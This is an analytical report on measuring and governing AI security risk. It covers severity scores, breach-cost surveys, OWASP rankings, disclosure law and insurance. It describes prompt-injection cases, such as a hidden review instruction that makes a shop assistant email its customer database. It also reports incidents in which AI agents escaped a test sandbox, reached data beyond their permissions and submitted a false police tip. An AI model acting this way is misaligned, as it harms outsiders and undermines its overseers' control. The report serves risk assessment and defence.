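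A lower score could be right if the protections stop the agent from reaching the internal systems. But M can take the same value for a text filter, which affects only likelihood, as for a refund cap, which affects severity, and OWASP lets assessors count either. OWASP sets the minimum for M at 0.67 because it thinks no protection can remove all the risk from an agent, and it calls this value provisional until organisations report how well their protections work.

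OWASP also warns against averaging scores or giving much weight to decimals, and says that two scores in the same band deserve the same priority. It says that AIVSS scores are not directly comparable with CVSS base scores, and that assessors must start from CVSS version 4.0. EchoLeak's published scores use version 3.1, so an assessor would first have to rescore it under version 4.0.

Treating scores within a band as equal makes AIVSS less useful for setting priorities. Under CVSS, three of OWASP's ten cases are critical, three are high, three are medium and one is low. After the AIVSS uplift, seven are critical and three are high. All ten scores assume weak mitigation, and realistic ratings for protections would spread the cases across more bands again.

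OWASP also surveyed its contributors in December 2025, and they rated failures of access control as the most severe risk to agents, followed by unsafe contact with critical systems and manipulation of goals. The average ratings of the ten risks differed by at most 31% of the scale, which OWASP takes as support for "a weighted, multi-factor scoring approach". But the formula gives every factor the same weight, and a survey of people who helped to write the scoring system is weak evidence that it works.

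### Decision trees

Some analysts who prefer to avoid numbers use Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), in which they answer a few multiple-choice questions and follow a decision tree to a category. CISA publishes its answers for many known vulnerabilities. For EchoLeak, it recorded that there was no known exploitation, that criminals could automate the attack, and that the technical impact was total. Even a choice between two options can be hard to settle. CISA had first called the impact partial, as the change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows.

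OWASP is working with partners on a version of SSVC for agents, to use alongside AIVSS. *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level*, from CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, sets out a decision tree with three questions: how much the agent can do without supervision, how far it adapts to its surroundings and to other agents, and how easily people can predict and check its behaviour. Each question has three possible answers, which makes 27 combinations. Four lead to the lowest level, "copilot", 16 to "specialist" and seven to "prime mover".

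CERT/CC recommends rating the whole system, and rating it again after major changes, instead of rating every vulnerability. This suits a small organisation, which can answer three questions in an afternoon and see exactly why the agent received its level. But the categories are broad, and some results look odd. For example, CERT/CC defines prime movers as having broad autonomy, yet an agent with very limited power to act can still be rated a prime mover if it adapts constantly and nobody can trace its behaviour.

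### Scores for agent add-ons

Hossain and colleagues, whose study of malicious skills compared ways of detecting them, also developed a severity score for these add-ons. A language model rates each skill from 0 to 3 on five qualities: how easily outside text can redirect it (I), how sensitive its data is (D), how hard its actions are to undo (A), how many people or systems it can affect (B) and how much more dangerous it becomes alongside other skills (K). The score is

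(2I + 1.5D + 1.5A + 2B + 2K) ÷ 2.7

which gives a result from 0 to 10. Their example is a skill that deletes messages from a mailbox on request. It rates 3 for redirection, 2 for sensitive data, 3 for irreversible actions, 1 for reach and 2 for chaining, for a score of 7.2.

CVSS can give very different results for such skills. Those that exposed data scored only 1.84 and those that brought in risky outside components scored 2.30, both in the low band. Yet the model classed both groups as suspicious because their instructions could lead an agent to leak data or load something harmful. Hossain and colleagues publish the two scores side by side instead of merging them, since a large gap suggests that the danger comes from the instructions and not the code. The same model chose the ratings behind both scores without running the skills, so the gap may partly reflect how that model tends to rate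 skills.

Their work also weakens one criticism of AIVSS. When they gave all five qualities equal weight, the average score for skills that poison an agent's memory changed only from 6.65 to 6.59. Malicious skills tend to rate high on several qualities at once, so the weights have little effect. Switching to equal weights changes the score more for an ordinary assistant with strong tools and no memory, or the reverse.

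The next table applies the three methods to the shop's assistant. The ratings are again illustrative. Hossain and colleagues designed their score for individual skills, not whole assistants.

| What the assistant has | AIVSS factor sum (OWASP) | Level (CERT/CC) | Score (Hossain and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public documents only | 2.5 | Copilot | 2.2 |
| One customer's record | 3.0 | Copilot | 4.8 |
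| 200,000 records and outgoing email | 5.0 | Specialist | 8.0 |
| The same, plus unapproved refunds | 5.0 | Specialist | 8.0 |

The score from Hossain and colleagues separates the first three assistants most clearly, because it has direct terms for sensitive data, irreversible actions and reach. The refunds don't change the result under any of the methods, because sending an email is already irreversible and the ability to send money can't raise that rating. A shop with 200 customers would get the same results as one with 200,000, since each method measures the kind of access an agent has and not how much that access exposes.

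### Scoring the whole attack

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, score complete attacks instead of single flaws. They cite earlier research finding that CVSS 3.1 barely distinguishes between attacks on language models when analysts score each one alone. Their method starts with something an attacker wants, such as patients' records from a hospital's AI assistant, and works backwards through the steps needed to get it. CVSS ratings for the steps show how feasible each route is, while the impact depends only on the goal.

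This approach keeps likelihood and severity separate, unlike AIVSS. It would also account for the refund losses, because the shop would draw one tree for stealing the customer list and another for draining the refund account, and estimate the loss for each. In the hospital example, many attacks passed through the same few points, so protecting one of them could block several routes.

The method takes more work than the others, and someone still has to estimate how much harm each goal would cause. But the shop can make these estimates in its own units, such as 200,000 customers to notify or $1,200 a minute in refunds. A manager can compare those figures with the price of a protection more easily than they could a score of 8.0.

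## What incident records and cost surveys show

Severity scores estimate only potential harm, so a manager who wants to know what breaches have cost can look at surveys of organisations that suffered one. The best known is an annual study that the Ponemon Institute, a research company, conducts for IBM. IBM (2026) reports that the latest edition covers 602 organisations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026, at an average cost of $4.99 million. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), Ponemon held 3,558 interviews in 16 countries and regions. IBM, which pays for the study and analyses the results, sells the kinds of security products that the findings support.

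### How the researchers estimate a cost

IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) bases its cost estimates on interviews with executives, finance managers and security staff, not on an audit of their organisations' accounts. The interviews cover four activities: detecting and investigating the breach, notifying people, helping victims afterwards, and coping with lost business. For each activity, interviewees mark the cost on a number line instead of giving an exact figure.

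Detection and lost business together make up about 63% ($3.18 million) of the average cost of a breach, according to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026). The researchers extrapolate the cost of lost business because a company can add up its investigators' invoices but has to estimate how many customers would have stayed without the breach.

They also leave out very small and very large breaches. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) gives the range as 2,590 to 115,380 records. If an online shop lost the details of 200,000 customers, the breach would be too large to include, and the largest known theft in the Klue campaign was about 120 times the upper limit.

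IBM defines a data breach as an event that puts confidential records at risk, and its *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) defines an AI-related breach as an attack on AI models or applications. These definitions exclude an assistant that paid $48,000 in false refunds without exposing any records, and apparently also an agent that deleted a database by mistake. The study therefore covers leaks and thefts much better than other harm an agent can do.

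Ponemon chose the organisations by judgement rather than at random, so nobody can calculate a margin of error. It also recruits a different group each year, so changes between editions may partly reflect who took part.

### What each percentage is a share of

Several of the study's percentages have different bases, which press accounts often mix up. The table converts the main percentages into approximate numbers of organisations.

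| Finding in the 2026 study | Base | Organisations |
|---|---|---|
| 21% had a breach of an AI model or application | All 602 | 126 |
| 92% lacked proper AI access controls | The 126 with such a breach | 116 |
| 40% used access controls on AI models and data | All 602 | 241 |
| 43% had a security incident involving shadow AI | All 602 | 259 |
| 25% faced an attack made with AI | The 331 with a malicious breach | 83 |

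Cybersecurity Dive (2026) describes the 43% as a share of security incidents, but the 2025 edition asked organisations whether they had experienced an incident involving shadow AI. A company with 50 incidents would answer yes if only one of them involved it. FM magazine's *Data breach costs climb as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026) begins by saying that attackers used AI in more than one in four breaches, but later correctly applies that share to malicious attacks, which were 55% of all breaches.

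### A gap of $0.63 million

Breaches involving AI cost an average of $5.33 million, about 13% more than the $4.70 million average for other breaches, according to *IBM finds 92% of companies hit by AI security breaches lacked basic* (Joos, 2026).

The $5.33 million average probably covers many more organisations than the 126 whose AI systems were breached. If only those organisations, 21% of the sample, had averaged $5.33 million and the rest $4.70 million, the overall average would be $4.83 million. For the overall average to be $4.99 million, the AI group has to be about 46% of the sample, which is close to the 43% that had a shadow AI incident. Breaches involving shadow AI averaged $5.39 million, so the remaining organisations must have averaged about $4.69 million, almost exactly Joos's figure for breaches without AI. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from shadow AI and not from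 attacks on AI systems that companies had approved.

Even this gap does not show that AI made the breaches more expensive, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A difference in the share of American organisations could explain the whole gap. The average American breach cost $11.5 million. If American organisations made up 11% of the sample, as they did in 2025, breaches elsewhere averaged about $4.2 million. The gap would then appear if 16% of the AI group and 7% of the other group were American.

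How thoroughly a company investigates could matter too. A company that spends heavily on investigators is more likely to discover that an employee's chatbot played a part, and the study includes their fees in the cost of the breach. Larger companies probably both use more AI and have more expensive breaches.

Chance could also produce a gap of this size. If the cost of individual breaches had a standard deviation of $5 million, about as large as the average, the average costs of two groups of 277 and 325 organisations drawn at random from the same population would differ by $0.63 million or more about one time in eight.

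The previous year's results, in the 2025 edition, give another reason for caution. Breaches that targeted an organisation's AI cost $4.46 million on average, compared with $4.44 million for all breaches, and a difference of $20,000 is negligible in a survey of this kind.

### Some AI breaches cost more than others

The 2026 averages vary widely by type of AI incident, as ComplexDiscovery lists them.

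| Type of AI incident | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Model inversion | $6.07 million |
| Prompt injection | $5.89 million |
| Cloud misconfiguration affecting AI | $5.25 million |
| Malicious model | $4.94 million |
| Model evasion | $4.72 million |
| Compromised application, API or plug-in | $4.37 million |

In model inversion, an attacker queries a model repeatedly and uses its outputs to reconstruct confidential training data. In model evasion, an attacker gives the model inputs designed to make it behave incorrectly.

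The two most common causes were compromised connections (applications, APIs and plug-ins) and cloud misconfigurations, at 27% each. Breaches through compromised connections cost the least of any type listed, and less than the average breach without AI. These causes fit IBM's view that many AI breaches come from ordinary weaknesses around the model, and the lower cost suggests that the consequences of such breaches are often no worse than usual.

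Prompt injection breaches appear to cost more than average, but that figure is based on few organisations. In 2025, 17% of organisations with an AI incident reported prompt injection, or about 13 organisations. The same share in 2026 would be about 21. In a group of 21, a single $20 million breach would raise the average by about $0.7 million, enough to account for most of the difference between the prompt injection average and the overall average.

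### The cost of shadow AI

The share of organisations reporting an incident involving shadow AI, meaning AI tools that staff use without approval, rose from 20% to 43% in a year. The average cost of these breaches rose from $4.63 million to $5.39 million. Staff were probably using more unapproved tools, but companies may also have become better at recognising them. In 2025, 11% of organisations didn't know whether they had had such an incident.

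The extra cost of shadow AI depends on the comparison. In 2026, it was $0.40 million measured against the average for all breaches, which includes the shadow AI breaches themselves, and about $0.70 million measured against the other organisations. The 2025 edition contains two figures that people often quote without explaining the difference. Shadow AI added $200,000 relative to the overall average, while breaches cost $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI than at those with little or none.

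In 2025, breaches involving shadow AI took 247 days to identify and contain, against 241 for all breaches, and exposed customers' personal data in 65% of cases, against 53%. Six extra days can explain little of these breaches' higher cost. The kind of data exposed may explain more, since trainees who paste letters into a free chatbot are likely to include their clients' details.

Companies that discover shadow AI may be worse organised in general. A company that doesn't know which chatbots its staff use may not know where its customer files are either, which would make any breach more expensive. Banning the chatbots would not remove that extra cost. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) notes that more than one in five organisations with a shadow AI incident paid a regulatory fine, but 32% of all breaches in the 2025 study led to one, so this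 figure doesn't show that shadow AI makes fines more likely.

### The 92% without access controls

Of the organisations whose AI systems suffered a breach, 92% lacked proper AI access controls, such as restricting each model to staff with a particular role. In 2025, the figure was 97%. These figures alone are weak evidence that the controls work, because organisations without AI breaches may lack them just as often.

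The nearest comparison is the 40% of all organisations in the study that used access controls on AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, about ten of the 241 organisations with controls (4%) would have had an AI breach, compared with 116 of the 361 without (32%).

The comparison is weaker than it looks, because an organisation can have some access controls without having "proper" ones. People who have just suffered an AI breach are also likely to judge their controls harshly. And every organisation in the study had suffered a breach, so the study leaves out those whose controls prevented one altogether. A better study would ask organisations about their AI controls, then count their breaches over the following year.

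Even then, the result would be about how likely a breach is, not how severe. To learn whether access controls make breaches less severe, researchers would have to compare the cost of AI breaches at organisations with and without those controls. The 2026 study includes only about ten organisations that had both an AI breach and access controls, which is too few for this comparison.

### Attacks made with AI are a separate group

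The most widely quoted figure from the 2026 study, $6 million, is the average cost of a breach in which the attacker used AI. Security Management mistakenly gives it as the average for all breaches. In 45% of the attacks that used AI, the attacker impersonated someone with a deepfake, an AI-generated imitation of a real person's voice or face. The victim may have had no AI systems of its own.

Malicious attacks made with AI cost $6.04 million on average, about 20% more than the $5.03 million average for those made without it. This gap is larger than the one for breaches involving AI systems, but the same cautions apply. Also, 11% of organisations with a malicious breach could not tell whether the attacker had used AI.

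IBM says AI-driven attacks increased by 56%, which matches a rise from 16% to 25%. But the 2025 edition of its report describes the 16% as a share of all breaches, while the 25% is a share of malicious breaches. If both descriptions are accurate, AI-driven attacks fell from 16% to about 14% of all breaches. IBM may have described one of the figures imprecisely.

### What OWASP's incident records add

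OWASP publishes a ranking of the ten main security risks in applications built on language models. OWASP (2026) says it tested the experts' ranking for the 2026 edition against thousands of real incidents. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the project collected 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 (86%) contained enough detail to classify. Practitioners' votes count for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident records for one-quarter.

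Excessive agency rose from sixth place to third in OWASP's list. OWASP uses the term for an AI system that can do damage because it has more functions, permissions or independence than it needs. Companies have connected models to many more tools since the previous edition, and Invicti says the votes and the incidents both clearly show that excessive agency is where damage is occurring. Part of the rise may come from the new method, since earlier editions did not use incident data in this way.

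OWASP kept prompt injection first in its ranking, even though incident records alone would have put it outside the top ten. It attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which security teams work hard to stop injections, so fewer successful ones reach a public database. OWASP therefore thinks the count understates the danger.

This explanation is plausible, but OWASP's count can't confirm it. The count would also be low if prompt injections were hard to notice, as ShadowLeak was, or if analysts classified them by their consequences. EchoLeak, for example, could count as prompt injection because of how the attack worked, or as disclosure of sensitive information because of what it exposed. The count could also be low because criminals find stolen passwords easier to use and seldom try prompt injection.

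Voters had considerable influence on the result. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the two rankings, prompt injection would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, and a risk ranked second in both would have beaten it with a score of 2. Sensitive information disclosure finished second, and Invicti says it is the only entry on which votes and records fully agree. OWASP must therefore have combined something other than simple ranks, or made an exception for prompt injection.

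Misinformation, meaning false output that people or other systems rely on, is the risk that practitioners ranked furthest below its place in the incident records. They put it near the bottom, but it was near the top in the records, and it finished seventh overall. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) notes that a false answer can influence an automated workflow or an agent's action as well as a person's decision. Security teams may be underestimating harm that needs no attacker, such as when a surveyors' assistant enters the wrong measurement in a drawing.

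This evidence doesn't measure severity directly. A database entry for a flaw nobody exploited counts as much as one for a flaw that ruined a company. The rise of excessive agency supports the idea that broad permissions cause problems, but it doesn't show how much money anyone lost.

### What companies tell investors

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, looked for AI harms in company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must publish their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers collected 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made suitable filings both before and after the incident.

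The researchers sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into 24 types, then checked whether each company had disclosed the type of risk that later caused harm. In 44.5% of incidents, the company disclosed the risk both before and after. In 5.2%, it disclosed the risk only afterwards, and in 50%, it disclosed it neither before nor after. In the remaining seven incidents, the company had disclosed the risk earlier but then dropped it.

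Company filings covered 67% of system failures, which include errors, unreliable systems and security vulnerabilities. They covered only 2% of harms to society at large, such as disinformation. The share of system failures that companies left out fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26.

But companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Meta's annual report of January 2026 mentioned "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents" as something that might happen. Allmendinger and colleagues note that Meta added agents to its list of risks without acknowledging that the risk had already become real. An investor who read only the filings would learn that many companies worry about AI, but almost nothing about what had gone wrong.

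Organisations that used somebody else's AI had warned of the relevant type of risk before 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that supplied the system. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that the user organisations may rely on general warnings about defective products. The difference matters because most organisations buy their AI systems, as the surveyors did.

The study is only indirect evidence about security breaches, because many of its incidents are car crashes or offensive chatbot replies. Five large companies account for 76% of the matched cases. The incident databases depend on news coverage, so they miss incidents that journalists never heard about. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

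Allmendinger and colleagues did not know what any incident cost, so they can't say whether companies kept quiet because their losses were small or despite large ones. For the biggest companies, small losses are a likely explanation. A $5 million breach would be trivial to Alphabet's investors, though it might bankrupt a 40-person firm. Listed companies would find it much harder to legally omit a loss large enough to threaten the business. The filings are therefore a poor guide to ordinary losses, but they might reveal an extreme one if it fell on a listed company rather than on its customers.

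### Two readings of the same figures

On one reading, AI adds modestly to the cost of an ordinary breach. The 2026 study found a 13% gap in cost, and the 2025 study found almost no gap for attacks on AI systems. The most common causes are familiar weaknesses such as compromised plug-ins and badly configured cloud services. Companies have to investigate, notify people and reassure customers, which costs about the same whether the thief used an AI agent's token or an employee's password.

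Alternatively, averages and under-reporting may hide rare but extreme losses. Suppose 999 in 1,000 AI breaches cost $5 million each and the other costs $2 billion. The true average is then about $7 million, but a study of 126 AI breaches has an 88% chance of missing any $2 billion breach and reporting an average of $5 million. IBM's study would probably miss such a breach even if it occurred, because it excludes breaches of more than 115,380 records.

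The study also treats each organisation separately. If a breach at one supplier exposes 700 customers, as the theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens may have done, any victims that take part in the study appear as separate companies with unremarkable losses, and the average does not show that they shared a cause.

Many breaches never appear in surveys. None of the Indian organisations in CERT-In's warning noticed that an AI model had entered their systems, and the three providers in Dragos's research learned of the thefts only when Dragos told them. Omitting unnoticed breaches does not necessarily make the average cost too low, though, because a company that never discovers a theft spends nothing on investigators or notification letters. Its own costs may be small while its customers bear the harm.

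The study period ended in February 2026, before an agent deleted PocketOS's database and the breaches at Vercel and Klue. Companies have been giving agents more powerful tools, so a survey of earlier breaches may understate what a similar failure would cost now.

The evidence for the first reading is better, but it applies only to medium-sized thefts of records. The second reading describes losses that the study was not designed to find. Public cases show how such losses could happen, but not yet that they are common. PocketOS recovered its data, and nobody is known to have exploited EchoLeak or the ServiceNow flaw. The Drift thefts reached hundreds of organisations, but the thieves stole tokens rather than manipulating the AI. Both readings may be correct, since AI could make a few breaches much worse while making little difference to most.

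### Data that could separate them

Researchers would first need cost data for breaches of all sizes, including very large ones. If AI affected only the extremes, the median cost would be similar with and without AI, while the most expensive 1% would cost far more when AI was involved. If AI raised the cost of every breach a little, both figures would rise by a similar proportion.

A useful study would compare breaches that involved an AI system with breaches that did not, matched by country, industry, company size and number of records. It should separate hijacked agents, stolen tokens and employees' use of unapproved chatbots, because these can lead to very different losses.

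The most useful missing information is what the AI system could do when the breach began. Two companies may both report prompt injection, even though one had an assistant that read public web pages and the other had an agent that could pay suppliers. If researchers knew each system's permissions, spending limits and approval rules, they could test whether broad access leads to larger losses. They would also need records of mistakes agents made without an attacker, and of attacks that a control stopped partway, because otherwise the data would leave out the cases where limits worked.

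To find the total cost of a breach that spreads through a supplier, someone would have to link the victims and add up their losses. Regulators and insurers are best placed to do this, since they may receive reports from many victims of the same event.

Rare losses will take time to measure. If a type of loss occurs in one AI breach in 1,000, researchers would need to study about 3,000 breaches to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. At 126 a year, IBM's study would take about 24 years to collect that many, even if it included breaches of every size.

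## Legal duties, liability and insurance

A company can fix an AI assistant in a week and still be dealing with regulators, customers and shareholders years later. Suppose the online shop belongs to a company listed in New York with worldwide sales of €800 million a year, and its 200,000 customers live in the European Union. At 10 am on a Monday, staff confirm that instructions hidden in a product review made the assistant email the whole customer database to a stranger.

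### Whom the shop has to tell

| Law | What starts the duty | Deadline | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), notice to the authority | The shop becomes aware of a personal data breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours, where feasible | €10 million or 2% of worldwide sales, whichever is higher |
| GDPR, notice to customers | The breach is likely to put them at high risk | Without undue delay | The same |
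| US securities rules, Form 8-K | The company decides that the incident is material | Four business days | No fixed scale |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | The maker of a high-risk AI system learns of a serious incident | Usually 15 days, but ten after a death and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | National law sets it |

Under the GDPR, the shop has until 10 am on Thursday to notify the data protection authority. It can report what it knows and add details later. The 72-hour deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of a breach, which European Data Protection Board guidelines define as being reasonably certain that an incident has compromised personal data. An odd alert on Sunday night would not start the 72 hours, though the shop would have to investigate it promptly. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the deadline to 96 hours and requiring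 notice only for high-risk breaches, so companies should check which version is in force.

Missing the deadline could cost the shop up to €16 million, but weak security usually costs more. In December 2024 Ireland's data protection authority fined Meta €251 million over a 2018 breach of Facebook accounts. Of this, €11 million was for poor notification and record-keeping, and €240 million was for failing to build data protection into the product's design and default settings. The GDPR requires companies to process, by default, only the data that each purpose needs. The shop would struggle to defend, under that rule, an assistant that can read 200,000 records to answer a question about one kettle.

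Customers can also claim compensation. In a November 2024 case about Facebook, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that losing control of personal data can be enough for a claim, and suggested about €100 per person. At that rate, the shop would owe €20 million if every customer claimed and €1 million if 5% did.

The American deadline runs from when a company decides that a breach is material to investors, rather than when it discovers the breach. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2023, the company must file within four business days of that decision, which it can't delay unreasonably. The rule covers systems that a company uses as well as those it owns, so a breach at its AI vendor counts. The SEC has also said that an accidental exposure can count, so one caused by an AI agent's mistake can too.

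A loss near the $5 million average for a breach would seldom be material to a company of this size, but losing the trust of every customer might be. The company also has to coordinate the two announcements, because a warning to 200,000 customers will reach investors anyway. Misleading statements can bring separate penalties. In October 2024, Unisys, Avaya, Check Point and Mimecast agreed to pay the SEC between $990,000 and $4 million each over how they described breaches to investors.

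### When the AI Act applies

The AI Act probably does not require a further report in this case. Its incident-reporting duty covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or judge creditworthiness, and an ordinary shopping assistant is not one. The duty could apply if the shop also used the assistant to decide who may buy on credit.

Even then, the breach would have to be a serious incident. The Act defines this as an incident or malfunction that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or an infringement of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A large leak might qualify under the last of these, because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU. The AI vendor, as the system's provider, has the main duty to report. The shop, as the deployer, would have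 to inform the vendor and the authorities.

Pustozerova and colleagues explain that the reporting duty in Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, but that a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Those requirements now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. The rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the same chapter as the requirements, so the reporting duty probably has little practical effect before those dates.

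Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. Under the Commission's code of practice for these developers, they should submit a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The hijacking of a shop's AI assistant would rarely count as one, even if the assistant ran on one of these developers' models.

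### Who pays when three companies are involved

The shop rents the assistant from a vendor, which built it on another company's model. Under the GDPR, the shop is the controller because it decides why and how to use the data. The vendor is a processor because it handles the data on the shop's instructions, and the model provider is usually another processor working for the vendor.

Regulators and customers will generally start with the shop, since it collected the data and chose to connect the database to outgoing email. The GDPR requires a processor that discovers a breach to tell the controller without undue delay, but sets no deadline in hours. The controller can still be fined if its processor is slow. In 2020 the Irish authority fined Twitter's Dublin company €450,000 for late notification and poor records, although the delay had arisen at its American parent, which was acting as its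 processor.

The shop can try to recover its losses from the vendor, but software contracts commonly cap a supplier's liability at the fees from the previous 12 months. If the shop pays €60,000 a year and the breach costs it €3 million, it could recover at most 2% of its loss under such a cap. Some contracts set a higher cap for data breaches, but even a cap of three times the annual fee would cover only 6%. Many contracts also exclude indirect losses, such as lost sales to customers who leave.

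The cap matters only if the shop can show that the vendor broke a promise. The vendor may reply that prompt injection is a known weakness that nobody can fully prevent, and that the shop chose the permissions. Both sides would need logs of what the assistant read and did to settle this, and the vendor may hold most of them. Only the vendor has a contract with the model provider, and that contract probably has a cap too, based on the much smaller sum the vendor pays to use the model.

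These limits don't bind the shop's customers. If the shop and the vendor are both responsible for the damage, the GDPR lets a customer claim the full amount from either one. The one that pays can then seek a share from the other, but the contract may limit how much the shop gets back. A large bank can negotiate better terms, while a small firm probably has to accept the vendor's standard ones.

The arrangement is partly fair. A vendor that charges €60,000 could not stay in business if it insured hundreds of customers against losses of €3 million each, and the customer is better placed to decide what the assistant can access. However, many customers set permissions without knowing how much of the risk they have agreed to carry.

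### When an agent harms outsiders

Contracts don't bind people who never dealt with the company. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its website chatbot gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

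Liability for negligence depends on whether the operator took reasonable care and whether its failure to do so caused the harm. Both are harder to determine when an AI agent chooses its own targets. WorkOS, which sells login and user-management software to other companies, encountered this problem in October 2026.

WorkOS's *October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), a notice published on 2 November, told customers that an attacker the company had not yet identified had used an AI-assisted attack framework to get into an internal sales application. The notice linked to reports on the growing use of AI agents in real intrusions and warned that the stolen details could make fraudulent messages look genuine.

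A security researcher read the notice and accepted responsibility. According to WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026), published four days later, the researcher had been running security tests with an agent framework called ARTEX. The agent left its test environment and found WorkOS's tool, which the researcher had not meant it to access.

The agent first got into the tool on 25 October and retrieved records in bulk on 30 October. It took business contact details, account histories, information about product use, and extracts from sales calls, support discussions and customers' Slack conversations. According to the update, a few support messages also contained the email addresses of customers' own users, a detail missing from the first notice. An employee noticed the unusual activity only after the bulk retrieval had ended.

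WorkOS published its own failings too. The tool was reachable from the internet, accepted a predictable credential meant for development work, had no rate limit, and lacked adequate monitoring. The company said that proper controls would have reduced or prevented the incident. That statement is useful to its customers, but a customer's lawyer could also quote it in a claim against the company. Fear of such claims gives other companies a reason to publish less.

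An independent forensics firm matched the researcher's evidence to WorkOS's logs, so the source of the intrusion is fairly certain. The claim that the data was deleted rests on the researcher's word. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026) notes that WorkOS has not said how many customers were affected. WorkOS now regularly tests its own internet-facing systems with ARTEX.

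The researcher's lack of intent would matter most in a criminal case, since US federal computer-crime law generally punishes intentional access. WorkOS still had to hire investigators, replace credentials and contact customers, regardless of intent. If it sued for those costs, a court might find that both sides had been careless, the researcher with a tool built to attack systems and WorkOS with its credential. Many courts would then divide the loss between them, though an individual researcher might be unable to pay a large share.

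### The false police tip

An AI developer can also be the operator whose agent harms an outsider. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes unintended actions by the company's Claude models, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and working around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal and says it notified every agency involved.

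In one case, Anthropic had told a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July the model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a tip saying it might have information. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reproduces the tip, in which the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic's instructions had forbidden logins, purchases, personal data and destructive submissions, but not forms in general.

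The police learned of the tip when Anthropic contacted them on 7 October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that no investigator had received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it, though the actual gap was 81 days. They called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

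Anthropic's legal exposure is probably small, because the tip did little damage and false-reporting offences usually require someone to know that the report is false. If detectives had questioned an innocent person because of the tip, that person would have had a much stronger claim. The spam filter prevented this, but Anthropic had no control over it.

Delayed detection also exposes a weakness in the notification laws. The GDPR's 72-hour deadline and the SEC's four-day deadline both depend on what a company knows, so an operator that rarely checks its agents' activity may learn of a breach later and report it later. Regulators can penalise inadequate monitoring only if they discover it.

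The operator of an AI agent may be the only party with evidence of what the agent did, and finding that evidence can require a very large search. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four earlier cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but did not discover the fourth, which dated from January, until August. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as serious. A small company that rents an agent, or an outsider who suspects that an agent has caused a loss, could not easily carry out such a search.

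### What insurance pays for

A cyber insurance policy typically pays for investigators, notification letters, data recovery and income lost while systems are down. It also usually covers legal defence and claims from people whose data leaked. Policies often cover regulatory fines only where the law allows it, and in many European countries insurance can't pay a GDPR fine.

The shop's leak fits this cover quite well, since a stranger obtained customers' records. Other AI failures fit less well because many cyber policies require a security failure or unauthorised access, and an agent that pays the wrong supplier by mistake may involve neither. If an attacker tricks the agent into paying, the insurer may treat the loss as payment fraud, which often has a much lower limit. Some insurers have tried to clarify their policies. In 2024 the cyber insurer Coalition added wording stating that its definition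 of a security failure includes those caused by AI.

Insurers of other business risks have done the opposite. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for many American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies cover injury, property damage and some other harms, such as defamation. The exclusions make little difference to the shop's leak, because general liability policies usually excluded data breaches already, but they could remove a business's cover if its chatbot defamed somebody.

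W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a much broader exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional errors. It removes cover for claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI by anyone, including claims over a chatbot's promises or the company's own statements about AI. If the shop's shareholders sued its directors for misleading them about the assistant's safety, a policy with this exclusion might pay nothing. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that W. R. Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked US regulators for permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

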